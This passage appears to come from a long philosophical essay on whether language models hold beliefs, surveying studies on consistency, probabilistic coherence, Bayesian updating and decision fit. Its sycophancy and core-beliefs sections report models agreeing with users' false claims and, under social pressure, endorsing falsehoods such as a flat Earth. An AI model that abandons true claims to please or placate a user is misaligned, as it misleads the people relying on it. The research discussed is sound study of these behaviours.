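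A model that wrongly reports what influenced its choice may still have used that information. The men in Hess's experiment couldn't say what had influenced them either. Freedman and Toni conclude that the models have "superficial beliefs" only in the weak sense that they choose as if local priorities guided them. They haven't shown that these priorities affect anything else. For example, they didn't test whether a model that favours efficacy when choosing between two drugs would also rely on it when designing a clinical trial.

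## Do language models contradict themselves?

A model that draws the right conclusions from a claim may still deny the claim when someone asks about it differently. To find such conflicts, researchers ask a model several related questions, usually in separate conversations, and check whether its answers are consistent. If they aren't, the model's beliefs may conflict, or it may have a settled belief that some of the questions fail to bring out.

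The most capable recent models' answers and choices are largely consistent with each other when they all depend on one uncertain fact. The probabilities these models assign to several related claims are less consistent, and it is harder to say why.

### Adding a sentence that shouldn't matter

Someone who knows when the museum is closed won't change her answer because the question follows a remark about how popular museums are. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) tested whether language models' answers are as stable. For example, they asked which EP (a short record) the singer Rosalía released in 2019, and put before the question a sentence saying that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career. That sentence is on the same topic but doesn't help answer the question.

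They collected 30 answers to each question in its original form and 30 with sentences like this added. A model's score is one minus the distance between the two sets of answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that answered "Monday" nine times in ten before the addition and five times in ten after it would score below 1. But a model that was evenly split between "Monday" and "Tuesday" both times would score 1, so a high score doesn't show that a model has settled on one answer.

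Wu and colleagues tested 16 models on six sets of questions and ten more models on one of those sets. The score is calculated without checking whether an answer is right, but right answers tended to score higher. On simple arithmetic problems, a randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one about 92 per cent of the time. The figure was 86 per cent when they instead measured agreement between answers to the same question asked repeatedly, and 84 per cent when they reworded the question. On high school statistics, the new score's figure was only 60 per cent, where guessing would give 50, although newer models tended to be steadier on those questions.

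We would expect this result if models more often believed their right answers and guessed their wrong ones. But a well-practised habit would also produce steady answers, so the result shows only that these answers have one feature of belief.

### Keeping a view while reasoning

A model's view could also shift as it reasons in writing, and the written steps would then be a poor guide to why it gave its answer. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's beliefs stay consistent as its context grows.

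Tsujimura and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct. On the usual test questions, which have one right answer, a strong model will tend to give the same answer before and after reasoning simply because it is right, while a weaker model may change its answer because it can't solve the problem. We could similarly ask a model to pick one of four equally suitable museums for a visitor. If it favoured one museum at first and ended up with another, without having written anything that counted against the first, we couldn't blame the difficulty of the question.

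Size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics did, but the models with this training also made more logical errors. Tsujimura and colleagues conclude that consistent belief and surface consistency don't always go together. That seems plausible, since a person can stick to her view throughout an argument full of bad steps, and can also write a tidy argument for a view she adopted halfway through.

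A guessing game in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) illustrates the same difference. One player sees a set of numbers, secretly chooses one and answers questions about it. A checker then looks for contradictions, such as answering that the number is below 5 and later that it is above 5. A contradiction is good evidence that the player didn't keep one number in mind. But a model could avoid contradictions without ever choosing a number, as long as its answers together always left at least one number possible.

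### Probabilities that should balance

Models often express doubt, and then the probability rules give a finer test than looking for flat contradictions. For any two claims A and B,

P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B).

Suppose A is that a randomly chosen day in England will be rainy and B is that it will be cold. The left side counts the days that are both rainy and cold twice. The right side also counts them twice, once under "and" and once under "or", so the two sides must be equal.

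Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.50 for rain, 0.40 for cold, 0.30 for both and 0.80 for at least one. The first two probabilities add up to 0.90 and the last two to 1.10. The rule requires these sums to be equal, so the model has broken it by 0.20. Given its first three answers, the last should have been 0.60, but we can't tell from the rule which of the four answers is wrong.

Tests of this kind on language models go back at least to 2024. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths tested four older models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2) on 24 pairs of events, half about the weather and half about politics. They asked for each probability separately and combined the answers into eight equations like the one above. All four models broke the rules, the larger models less than the smaller.

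The errors had a pattern that psychologists had already found in people. Equations with the same number of terms on each side came out roughly right on average. Equations with an extra term on one side were out, and those with two extra terms were out by about twice as much. Zhu and Griffiths explain this with a model of human judgment called the Bayesian Sampler. It assumes that a person has coherent underlying probabilities but can consult them only by drawing a few samples, as if by imagining a few days, and then moves the result towards the middle of the scale to allow for the small sample. If the underlying probability is θ, the average answer is

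(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β),

where N is the number of samples and β measures how strongly she moves towards the middle. With N = 8 and β = 1, every answer is 0.8θ + 0.1.

| | Underlying probability | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rainy | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cold | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Rainy and cold | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Cold but not rainy | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Rainy or cold | 0.70 | 0.66 |

The underlying probabilities obey all the rules. The answers pass the first test, since 0.50 + 0.42 and 0.26 + 0.66 both come to 0.92. But the answers for "rainy" and "cold but not rainy" should add up to the answer for "rainy or cold", and they add up to 0.76 instead of 0.66.

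So incoherent answers can come from coherent beliefs. Zhu and Griffiths didn't show that this happens in language models, and they acknowledge that a rival theory, in which random noise corrupts the samples, fits the models' answers as well. But on both theories, the incoherence arises when probabilities are turned into answers.

A system can also pass such tests without having any view. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) points out that if every question has three possible answers, a system could satisfy every rule in that study's tests by giving each answer a probability of one third and each denial two thirds, whatever the question was about. The same study mentions that GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its denial add up almost exactly to 1, so at least the simplest of these errors may be disappearing.

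### More confident about the harder question

Developers usually judge a model's confidence by its calibration. If a model is calibrated, then, for example, 70 per cent of the answers it gives a probability of 0.70 are correct. But a model that is right 60 per cent of the time could be perfectly calibrated by giving every answer a probability of 0.60. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) therefore uses a set of tests called CoherenceBench to check whether models' confidence also obeys the rules of probability.

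One test uses two-step questions, such as "On which day is the painting's museum closed?" The easier version supplies the first answer by naming the museum. A model should normally be at least as confident about the easier version, because there is one fewer step to get wrong. In the main experiment, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen family was less confident about the easier version 31 per cent of the time.

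This figure depends on how Matta and colleagues measured confidence. They asked each question 16 times and took the share of replies that gave the most common answer. When they instead asked the model to state the probability that it was right, it broke the rule only 4.9 per cent of the time. The second method looks better only because the model nearly always said it was almost certain, which leaves little room for one number to exceed another. The stated probabilities did very badly on a different test, in which the model's confidence in all the different answers it had given to a question should add up to 1. The total was off by about 5 on average, as it would be if the model had named six different years for the same event and been nearly certain of each.

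The method that produced the 31 per cent figure is not well calibrated in general either. Counting replies was the best calibrated of the three methods that Matta and colleagues tried, but the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy was still about 25 percentage points.

Some of the 31 per cent may not be incoherence. Suppose a model wrongly believes that the painting is in the Harwick Museum, and knows that the Harwick is closed on Mondays. It will confidently answer "Monday" to the two-step question. If the easier question then names the museum where the painting actually hangs, and the model knows little about that museum, its confidence should fall. The rule therefore applies only if the model already accepts the right first answer, although Matta and colleagues hold that the way the questions are built makes it apply to every pair. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*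 (2024) counts a failure to draw a conclusion only if the model has accepted both premises, a precaution that would help here.

Matta and colleagues recognise that a broken rule could mean either that the model's beliefs are incoherent or that the method doesn't measure them properly. They propose attributing the fault to the beliefs if a measure breaks the probability rules but stays the same when someone rewords the question. Counting replies doesn't meet this condition, since rewording a question changed the measured confidence by 0.16 on average. By their own standard, the 31 per cent doesn't show that the model's beliefs are incoherent, although they describe it as a failure of the model.

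They repeated the two-step test on five other models, with at most 200 questions each. The rates ranged from 14 per cent for a small Llama model to 40 per cent for a somewhat larger one, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite at 24 per cent. These estimates are rough and show no clear improvement with size. None of the models is among the strongest of 2026.

Developers can also train models to be more coherent. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.80 that the museum is closed and 0.40 that it isn't. She should be willing to pay 80 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the museum is closed, and 40 cents for one that pays a dollar if it isn't. Exactly one ticket will pay, so she is certain to lose 20 cents. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, Matta, Naphade and Zou trained a model by penalising it whenever its probabilities would let someone make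 a Dutch book against it. This improved its coherence more than training it to give accurate probabilities did, even on kinds of question that weren't in the training. The model may have acquired more coherent beliefs, or it may only have learned to give numbers that add up.

### Learning too little from the evidence

A coherent believer must also revise her probabilities correctly. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested this in base models. They measured the probability a model assigns to "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" after the words "My favourite author is". Then they added evidence before these words, such as "I prefer reading social observers", and measured again.

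Bayes' theorem lets us state the rule of conditionalisation in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if Austen is the favourite ÷ its probability if Shakespeare is).

If the odds start even and an Austen reader is eight times as likely to make the remark, the new odds should be 8 to 1 for Austen, or a probability of 0.89. Imran and colleagues got the probabilities of the evidence from the model itself, so they were testing whether its updates were consistent with those probabilities.

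They made 6,460 such comparisons for each model and calculated the correlation between the changes that Bayes' theorem required and the changes they observed, both on a logarithmic scale. The correlation was 0.48 for the smallest version of GPT-2, and 0.74 for the largest Llama model (8 billion parameters) and the largest Qwen model (15 billion) they tested. Larger models nearly always did better than smaller ones from the same family.

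But a correlation can be high even if a model always moves too little, and every model did. The largest Qwen model moved about 48 per cent as far as it should have on the logarithmic scale. At that rate, evidence that should take it from even odds to 8 to 1 would take it only to about 2.7 to 1, or a probability of 0.73. Imran and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect it has something to do with any particular sentence of evidence being much less probable than a famous author's name.

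These are probably not the model's own beliefs. At most, the model has a view about an imaginary speaker's favourite author, and Hofweber and colleagues would deny that a base model generally has beliefs at all. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies the same measure in games, both to probabilities that a model states and to probabilities that a probe reads from its activations. These are better candidates for beliefs, because a player's next move should depend on what it thinks its opponent is hiding.

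### Do choices follow from stated probabilities?

If a doctor says that two patients are equally likely to have heart disease but treats only one of them, we might wonder whether she told us what she really thinks. In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used this idea to test whether a model's stated probabilities could be the beliefs behind its choices. They gave each model descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of a condition. In a separate conversation, they asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

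Suppose a model gives each patient in a large group a 0.30 probability of heart disease, but diagnoses the disease in only some of them. If those patients turn out to have it more often than the rest, the model's diagnoses must have drawn on information that its stated probability left out. If the stated probability were its full belief, its diagnoses within this group would be unrelated to who was actually ill.

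Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks, and found some connection of this kind in all 16 combinations. In the worst case, knowing who was actually ill reduced the error in predicting a model's choices by 23 per cent, on a standard measure. In four cases the reduction was less than 1 per cent or zero. In most cases the connection remained after the team accounted for the patients' details, which might have given a model reasons to treat certain kinds of patient differently.

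A model should also become more willing to diagnose a condition as its stated probability rises. GPT-5 with high reasoning passed this test on every task. Llama 4 failed half of the comparisons between diagnosing diabetes and ruling it out.

The last test concerned only the rules of probability. Suppose a description leaves out a patient's age, and the model gives even odds that the patient is over 60. If it gives a probability of 0.30 for heart disease in patients over 60 and 0.10 in younger ones, it should give 0.20 when it doesn't know the age. All the models typically missed this average by more than a simple statistical program did. No model was best throughout, and the models whose choices best fitted their probabilities did not reliably do better on this test.

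A model's stated probabilities can fit its choices without fitting each other. For example, the probability it gives for a patient may be close to the one that guides its diagnosis, even if it doesn't match the average of the probabilities it gives for older and younger patients. An interpretationist will care more about the fit with choices, because that fit lets us predict what the model will do.

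### One number behind sixteen answers

Yamin and colleagues took a model's stated probability as the candidate for its belief. Smolin and Wilder instead treat the belief as hidden, something we can infer only imperfectly from each answer. If a model has a degree of belief that a patient has kidney disease, we should be able to estimate it from some of the model's answers and use that estimate to predict the others.

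Smolin and Wilder chose three kinds of uncertain question: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will give the higher result. They used 500 cases of each kind. For each case, they requested a numerical probability, two rougher judgments of likelihood, and 13 decisions, such as whether to test the patient.

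Many of the decisions came in matched sets. In one version, the instruction might be to test the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20 per cent. In another, missing a case might be four times as bad as a needless test. A third might offer a bet that wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. For someone who only wants the best result on average, all three set the same threshold of 20 per cent. A model with a degree of belief of 0.30 that the patient has the disease should answer yes to each of them, and no to the versions that set the threshold at 33 per cent.

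Real choices are less tidy, so Smolin and Wilder assume only that a yes becomes more likely as the belief rises above the threshold:

logit P(yes) = α + β × (logit z − logit τ).

Here z is the hidden degree of belief, τ is the threshold, and logit *x* is the logarithm of *x* / (1 − *x*). The number α represents any general leaning towards yes or no, and β measures how sharply the model's choices depend on its belief. With α = 0, β = 5 and a belief of 0.30, the predicted rate of yes answers is about 94 per cent at a threshold of 20 per cent and about 32 per cent at a threshold of 33 per cent.

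They first fitted numbers like α and β on one group of cases. For each new case, they inferred z from some of the model's answers and used it to predict the answers they had held back. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of cases correctly and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. Allowing each case two hidden numbers instead of one made no detectable difference.

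A flexible enough formula could fit almost any behaviour, so the harder tests are more impressive. Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on two of the three kinds of decision and predicted the third. They also fitted it on two subjects, such as medicine and Werewolf, and predicted decisions in the third. For the most capable models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, the predictions stayed accurate even when both the kind of decision and the subject were new. Wilder explains elsewhere why the formula has to come from a theory of rational choice. Any behaviour makes sense if we can attribute bizarre enough beliefs and desires, so attributing them is useful only if it commits us to a prediction about what a reasonable believer would do next.

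This is the best evidence so far that a single degree of belief can explain what a model does in quite different tasks. But all 16 requests in each case are about the same yes-or-no question, so the test doesn't show whether a model that thinks a patient probably has kidney disease also believes what follows from this about her diet. It therefore supports sameness of answer and sensible choice much more than closure.

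### Is the fault in the belief or in the question?

Smolin and Wilder found that the weaker models' threshold for saying yes depended on how the decision was presented. Models often needed to be surer to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent instruction. A model could therefore give a 60 per cent chance of disease and turn down a bet that was favourable at that probability. But its answers to each version of the decision still rose and fell with the same hidden number. This suggests that the contradiction comes mostly from an unreliable way of turning a fairly steady belief into decisions.

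These effects had largely disappeared in the strongest models. For those models, a single stated probability also predicted their other answers over 90 per cent as well as everything else they said about the case did. Asking a strong model how likely something is has therefore become a reasonable way to predict what it will do, at least for questions like these.

We can't yet explain the remaining incoherence between related claims in the same way. When GPT-5's figure for a patient of unknown age doesn't match the average of its figures for older and younger patients, it may have no coherent view, or it may have one and report it imperfectly, as the Bayesian Sampler would suggest. Yamin and colleagues compared the model's choices only with its figure for the patient as described. To decide between the explanations, someone would have to test whether the model's choices are more coherent with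 one another than its figures are, for example by having it diagnose the same patient first without an age and then with each age.

Researchers can also avoid depending on a model's answers by looking inside the model. Mendozza and Søgaard measured coherence with probes, which they adjusted so that the outputs could serve as probabilities. They also measured it by checking whether a probe trained on one set of statements worked on others. Some of their most encouraging results came from single attention heads, small components that pass information from one part of a text to another. But probes can be wrong too, as earlier ones were on negated sentences, so the moderate coherence that Mendozza and Søgaard report could come partly from the probes.

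Some disagreement between a model's answers is real rather than an effect of how the question was asked. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason in writing about a case five separate times without settling on a probability. They then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. Answers that followed the same reasoning were much closer to one another than to the rest, and differences in reasoning explained about half of the variation. In the game Werewolf, one run of the model might come to suspect a player as it reasoned, while another run with the same weights and transcript did not. The suspicion also showed in the first run's decisions, which were easier to predict from its own stated probabilities than from the other run's.

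Whether this is incoherence depends on what the believer is. If each conversation has its own believer, the two runs are like two jurors who heard the same evidence and reached different conclusions. Matta and colleagues in effect treat the model as a single believer when they compare answers across conversations, since they think the rules of probability still apply to someone who is asked on two occasions. That is true of a person, who remembers her first answer or could be reminded of it, but a model that starts each conversation afresh has no access to what it concluded in the others.

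## Can use in inference tell belief apart from supposition, role play and compliance?

A barrister who privately thinks her client is guilty can still reason from the claim that he is innocent. She draws its obvious consequences, such as that somebody else had the key. She rejects what conflicts with it, such as the neighbour's report of seeing him leave, and she relies on it when she plans her questions.

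Mathematicians and actors reason from claims they don't believe. A mathematician supposes that there is a largest prime number in order to derive a contradiction. An actor playing a jealous husband works out what the husband would conclude from a lost handkerchief. Language models similarly draw many of the consequences of a false claim that follows the words "Imagine that". So drawing a claim's consequences isn't sufficient for believing it, even if it is necessary.

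But the barrister's reasoning differs from a believer's outside the courtroom. If her client is acquitted and offers to look after her house while she is away, she will make an excuse, because outside court she assumes he is guilty. This is also a difference in inference, so inference may still identify belief if we look at where a person uses a claim as well as whether she uses it.

An undercover police officer is harder to detect, because she may keep up a false identity in every setting for years. But she also believes that she is undercover, and that belief would guide her if her superiors called her in. A dispositionalist can count this disposition even if the call never comes. Her case shows that it can be difficult to test for a belief, but not that her reasoning matches a believer's in every possible situation.

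### Accepting a claim without believing it

The philosophers Michael Bratman and L. Jonathan Cohen both distinguish belief from acceptance, which is roughly the use of a claim as a premise. In one of Bratman's examples, someone planning a building project assumes the cost will be at the top of the estimates, because running out of money halfway would be a disaster. If a friend offered her a bet on the final cost, she wouldn't rely on that figure. Bratman holds that a reasonable person can accept a claim in one context and not in another, while her beliefs at a given time stay the same across contexts. She can also accept a claim because it is useful to do so, but she can't believe it for that reason.

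According to Cohen, someone believes a claim if they are disposed to feel that it is true when they consider it, and accepts it if they adopt a policy of using it as a premise. He thinks that accepting claims commits a person to accepting what follows from them, but that belief carries no such commitment. On his account, use in inference is therefore better evidence of acceptance than of belief, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use it as a criterion of belief.

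Schwitzgebel's pragmatic defence suggests replying that a feeling which led to no inferences would tell us little about what a person would do. Such a feeling would also be hard to look for in a language model. But if Cohen is right, tests of inference can show at most that a model accepts a claim.

Neil Van Leeuwen's account of "factual belief" is more helpful here. Suppose two children pretend that a sofa is a boat and the carpet is the sea. One of them falls off, and they agree that she is soaking wet. They rely on their belief that water makes people wet, both in the game and outside it. But the game doesn't change what they believe, so neither child fetches a real towel. Van Leeuwen holds that factual beliefs operate in every practical setting, that they govern other attitudes, so that we rely on them to fill in the details of what we imagine, and that they are vulnerable to evidence.

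### What a test has to add

These distinctions suggest three things to check once a model has shown that it can draw a claim's consequences. The first is whether it relies on the claim in unrelated contexts. A model that only supposes the museum opens on Mondays, in order to plan a tour, shouldn't use that supposition to correct the museum's brochure.

The second is whether the model relies on the claim without prompting, even while it is imagining something else. If a user asks for a realistic story about a tourist who arrives at the museum on a Monday, a model that believes the museum is closed that day should tend to write that he finds the doors locked. One story wouldn't be enough to show belief, because fiction writers can change opening hours.

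The third is whether the model still relies on the claim when the pretence ends. The user has to end it without implying that the claim is false. "Stop pretending that the museum is open" implies that it is closed, so a model that was only complying would drop the claim. The user would do better to say that the exercise is over and ask for help with a real trip.

| | Believing it | Supposing it | Playing a part | Saying it to please |
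|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draws consequences when asked | Yes | Yes | Yes, in character | Perhaps |
| Relies on it in unrelated tasks | Yes | No | Only in character | No |
| Relies on it without a reminder | Usually | During the exercise | Only in character | Rarely |
| Relies on it after the pretence ends | Yes | No | No | Only if it still pleases |

These are tendencies, and some states may not fit any column. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* discusses Andy Egan's suggestion that some delusions lie halfway between belief and imagination. For example, people with Capgras delusion are convinced that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but they don't seem to fit this into a wider account of who did it or why. A model could similarly use a claim widely but not respond to evidence against it, or respond to such evidence but use the claim only narrowly. Reporting both results may then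 be more informative than deciding whether the state is a belief.

### Agreeing with the user

Language models often endorse a false claim because a user has made it, which researchers call sycophancy. The usual explanation is that people gave higher ratings to answers that agreed with them, so training taught models to seek approval. On that explanation, the model complies without changing its beliefs.

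If a model agrees with a user out of compliance, it should agree less when the user can't see its answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this on four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a user's claim in favour of a plausible wrong answer. They told the model either that the user would see its reply or that only an independent grader would, and in both cases that its score depended only on being correct. The user's claim moved the models towards the wrong answer by a similar amount in both cases. A separate check indicated that the models understood who would see their answers.

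False claims from apparently credible sources, such as experts or reference works, also changed the models' answers, and did so far more often than the user's own opinion. When the user and a source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer tended to side with the more trustworthy source. But an unsupported claim influenced the models more when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

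Shapira and colleagues conclude that this kind of sycophancy is partly a fault in how models take in new information, which leads them to give a user's word more weight than it deserves. Models that resist users may also resist good evidence. In one comparison, Claude Opus 5 adopted a suggestion 21 per cent of the time when it came from the user and 27 per cent of the time when it came from a credible source. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78 and 98 per cent.

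This is good evidence against the idea that models agree only when there is someone to please. But training could have given models a habit of agreeing that persists even when there is no one to please. The experiment also measured only which answer a model chose, so it doesn't show whether the model would rely on the user's claim for anything else.

A model's written reasoning sometimes suggests acceptance. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) examined sentences associated with a small reasoning model agreeing with users' wrong suggestions. In 22 per cent of them, the model treated the suggestion as a constraint on its answer instead of a hypothesis to test, much as the barrister treats her client's innocence. In another 41 per cent, it built a plausible but incorrect argument for the suggestion, as either a believer or a barrister might.

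Agreement with a true claim is no easier to interpret. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts a reply as genuine agreement when a user says that 18 − 12 = 6 and the model agrees, with or without praise for the user's "truly insightful question". This label helps separate correct answers from flattery, but a model that agreed with every user would give the same reply.

### Two conversations about Mondays

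Suppose a user insists that the museum is open on Mondays, and the model agrees. When she asks it to plan her week, it puts the museum on Wednesday and a walk by the river on Monday, "since the museums will be closed". The model has asserted her claim, but its plan assumes the claim is false. Similarly, a model might flatter a user by agreeing that her essay is ready to send to a journal, then draw up a timetable that allows two weeks for rewriting the argument.

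This pattern is evidence that the model complied with the user without believing her. It also gives us some reason to think that the model still believes the museum is closed on Mondays, because it relies on that claim. However, it may just have copied a typical itinerary. To check, we could start one new conversation in which the user says nothing about Mondays and another in which she pastes in an official notice of Monday opening. If the notice changes the plan but her own claim didn't, the model can take Monday opening into account but didn't do so on her word alone.

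Another possible explanation is fragmentation, in which one view guides the model's conversation and another guides its planning. Compliance would be the better explanation if the model's assertion varied with what the user seemed to want while its plans stayed the same. The difference matters for agents because they act as well as talk. As *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) points out, persuasion that changes only what an agent says may have little effect on its later tasks.

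Now suppose that the model agrees with the user that the museum is open on Mondays and then uses the claim. It plans a Monday visit, drafts a message asking a friend to meet her there, and later, when she asks about lunch on Monday, suggests the museum café. But in a new conversation it says that the museum is closed on Mondays. The claim guided several tasks without a reminder, which is evidence that the model at least accepted it. To tell whether the model also believed it, we would need to know whether it kept relying on the claim in the original conversation after any pretence had ended.

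The model's answer in the new conversation is weak evidence about whether it believed the user. Nothing she said carries over, so the model would go back to its old answer either way. Facts that developers implant by training can carry over, because training changes the weights.

The same point limits a check in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), which asked GPT-4o-mini the original question again "without persuasion context" to confirm that its belief had really changed. The check can catch a model that agrees only while someone is pressing it. But if the model still gives its new answer, and not by chance, something from the conversation must still be in the context, since nothing else has changed. The check therefore can't show that the model would keep its new view in other conversations.

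### "But I don't believe it"

A candid report from the model that put the museum on Wednesday might be, "The museum is open on Mondays, but I don't believe that it is." The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that such a sentence is absurd to assert even though it could be true. On the usual explanation, people who assert something present themselves as believing it, so the second half of the sentence denies the belief that the first half conveyed. The absurdity disappears if the speaker is only reading the first half aloud, and so not asserting it.

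Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 models recognise this. They asked the models whether it makes sense for a speaker called Robin to say, for example, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." The models generally accepted such denials of belief less often than harmless sentences ending in "but that's okay", and more often than contradictions ending in "but it isn't". People rank the sentences in the same order. When Robin was reading the first half from a worksheet, acceptance of the denials of belief rose by an average of 53 percentage points for models that reasoned in writing first, and by 40 points for models that didn't. Acceptance of the harmless sentences rose by 6 and 15 points respectively.

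The models can therefore usually tell an assertion from a recital. To find out whether they do so by thinking about the speaker, Zheng and colleagues used a standard model of communication, in which a listener works out a speaker's situation from what she says:

L(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S(u | s).

Here L(s | u) is the probability the listener assigns to Robin being in situation s after she says u. It is proportional to P(s), the probability of that situation before she spoke, multiplied by S(u | s), the probability that she would say u in it. If she would never say u in some situation, S(u | s) is zero, and the listener should rule that situation out.

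The models often gave inconsistent answers about what a person would say and who might say it. Suppose Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but still feels that it will give way, and so believes that it isn't safe. Most of the models predicted that she would say it wasn't safe, and wouldn't say "It's safe, but I don't believe that." When asked separately who might say that sentence, many of these models counted Robin as a possible speaker. When they wrote out their reasoning, the four families of models still counted as possible 27 to 58 per cent of the situations that their own predictions had ruled out.

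In their written reasoning, the models often named Moore's paradox or stated the rule that a sincere assertion implies belief. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models seem to have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences instead of a requirement on speakers. If so, the rule is a little like Stich's stored rules of grammar, since the models can use it to judge a sentence but not to work out who would say it.

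The models were judging Robin's assertions, so the results don't show whether the models' own assertions express beliefs. Even a liar knows that assertions imply belief. But the results suggest that if a model asserts a claim and then doesn't rely on it, this is probably not because it can't tell asserting from reciting.

### Giving up what everyone knows

It can be reasonable for a model to take a user's word about a museum's opening hours, because those change. It is more surprising if a user can talk the model out of the belief that the Earth is round. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) looked for beliefs that support so many others that a believer should keep them even when she can't answer an argument against them.

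They tested five claims: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth isn't flat, that evolution is true, that the Apollo Moon landing was real, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They regard the claim about Madrid as the least central. They used eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, and eight successors in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each conversation began with the model rejecting a false statement. The researchers then applied social pressure and raised general doubts about whether a language model can know anything, but offered no evidence against the claim being tested.

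A model counted as giving way if it endorsed the false statement or openly suspended judgment about the true one. Admitting uncertainty while still affirming the true statement didn't count, nor did discussing the false one only as a hypothesis.

Every model eventually gave way, the older ones typically within three to eight turns. Some newer ones resisted social pressure and rejected the premises of opposing arguments, but gave way after further sceptical argument. Sokol and colleagues take this as evidence that the five claims weren't core beliefs for these models under these conditions, but don't conclude that the models have no core beliefs.

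Their method shows that models can give way but not how often, because they counted a model as giving way on a claim if it did so in any one of five conversations. Their summary of the results also doesn't separate models that endorsed a falsehood from those that suspended judgment, though withholding judgment about the Earth's shape is a much smaller concession than calling it flat. The paper says in one place that a conversation stopped once the model gave way and in another that it always ran for 20 turns. The difference matters because a model that soon returned to the truth would look more like one that had failed to defend its view than one that had changed its mind.

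They didn't test people under the same pressure, so they don't claim to have found a difference between models and humans. They note that, at the point of giving way, no model kept the claim while conceding that it couldn't answer the argument, but a model that did this would not have counted as giving way.

They also acknowledge that the models may have been pretending. They discouraged hypothetical agreement and excluded replies that were explicitly hypothetical, but a model can play along without saying so. After agreeing that the Earth was flat, GPT-4o said that the horizon was a boundary and that the sun circled overhead like a lamp. Someone who believed the claim would draw such consequences from it, but so would someone making up a story about a flat Earth.

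The protocol recorded the models' statements about each claim, not whether they relied on it elsewhere. It would be useful to also ask a model that had retracted 2 + 2 = 4 to add up a bill for two coffees and two teas at a pound each. If its total was four pounds, we would have better reason to think it had conceded the argument than that it had stopped believing the claim. Similarly, a student who agrees in a philosophy seminar that she can't know she has hands will still use them to pick up her bag.

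### Whose belief would it be?

Someone might object that the believer could be a character that exists only in one conversation, in which case it isn't surprising that its beliefs don't appear in others. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) argue that such characters plausibly have beliefs if interpretationism is correct.

They first explain why characters in ordinary role play don't have beliefs. Roberta and Callum are playing Dungeons and Dragons, with Roberta as the Ruthless Queen and Callum as Cadenza the Bard. We can predict the Queen's behaviour from Roberta's own beliefs about the Queen and her desire to keep the game going. Callum can also predict it by attributing beliefs and desires to the Queen herself, which might seem to make her a believer on an interpretationist view, but the explanation based on Roberta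 predicts it at least as well and needs two minds instead of four. It also works better when the pretence breaks down, for example when Callum stops the game to complain that Roberta has broken the rules.

Keeling and Street think a chatbot's character has no such player behind it. Several models, or several copies of one, may produce the replies in a single conversation. They also cite evidence that, outside user-assistant conversations, chatbots behave much like base models and show no unified psychology of their own.

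The philosopher Jonathan Birch holds that a chatbot's character is an illusion in the user's mind. Keeling and Street compare this with the film *Cast Away*, in which a stranded man befriends a volleyball, Wilson. If the man's brother joined him, they could not check their theories of what Wilson was thinking, but two people with theories about a chatbot's character can check them against its next reply.

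Birch also objects that a data centre in Vancouver might produce one reply and a data centre in Virginia the next, with only the transcript to connect them. Keeling and Street answer that the character belongs to the conversation and not to any one copy of the model. In *The Princess Bride*, several men take on the role of the Dread Pirate Roberts in turn, and the character can continue as long as each man carries on the relevant dispositions.

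On their view, the model that planned a Monday visit, or at least its character, may have believed the user. Chalmers could say the same of his virtual entity. But their view wouldn't explain away the core-beliefs results, because Sokol and colleagues looked for stability within a single conversation.

It also doesn't remove the problem of supposition, because a character can itself suppose things and play parts. Imagine that a chatbot's usual assistant character is playing the guide who thinks the museum never closes, and the user says that the game is over and asks about a real trip. If the assistant tells her to avoid Monday, its own beliefs explain both what the guide said and why the advice changed, just as Roberta's beliefs explain what the Queen says. By Keeling and Street's reasoning, we then don't need to credit the guide with beliefs. If the assistant still recommends Monday, without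 any new evidence about the opening hours, that explanation fails, and we have more reason to think that something in the conversation believes the museum is open.

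## Do human believers meet these standards, and what follows if they do not?

People also contradict themselves, miss obvious consequences and change their answers when someone rewords a question. Psychologists have documented these lapses for decades, but hardly anyone concludes from them that people have no beliefs. Anyone who denies that a language model has beliefs because of similar lapses therefore needs to explain why they matter more in a model.

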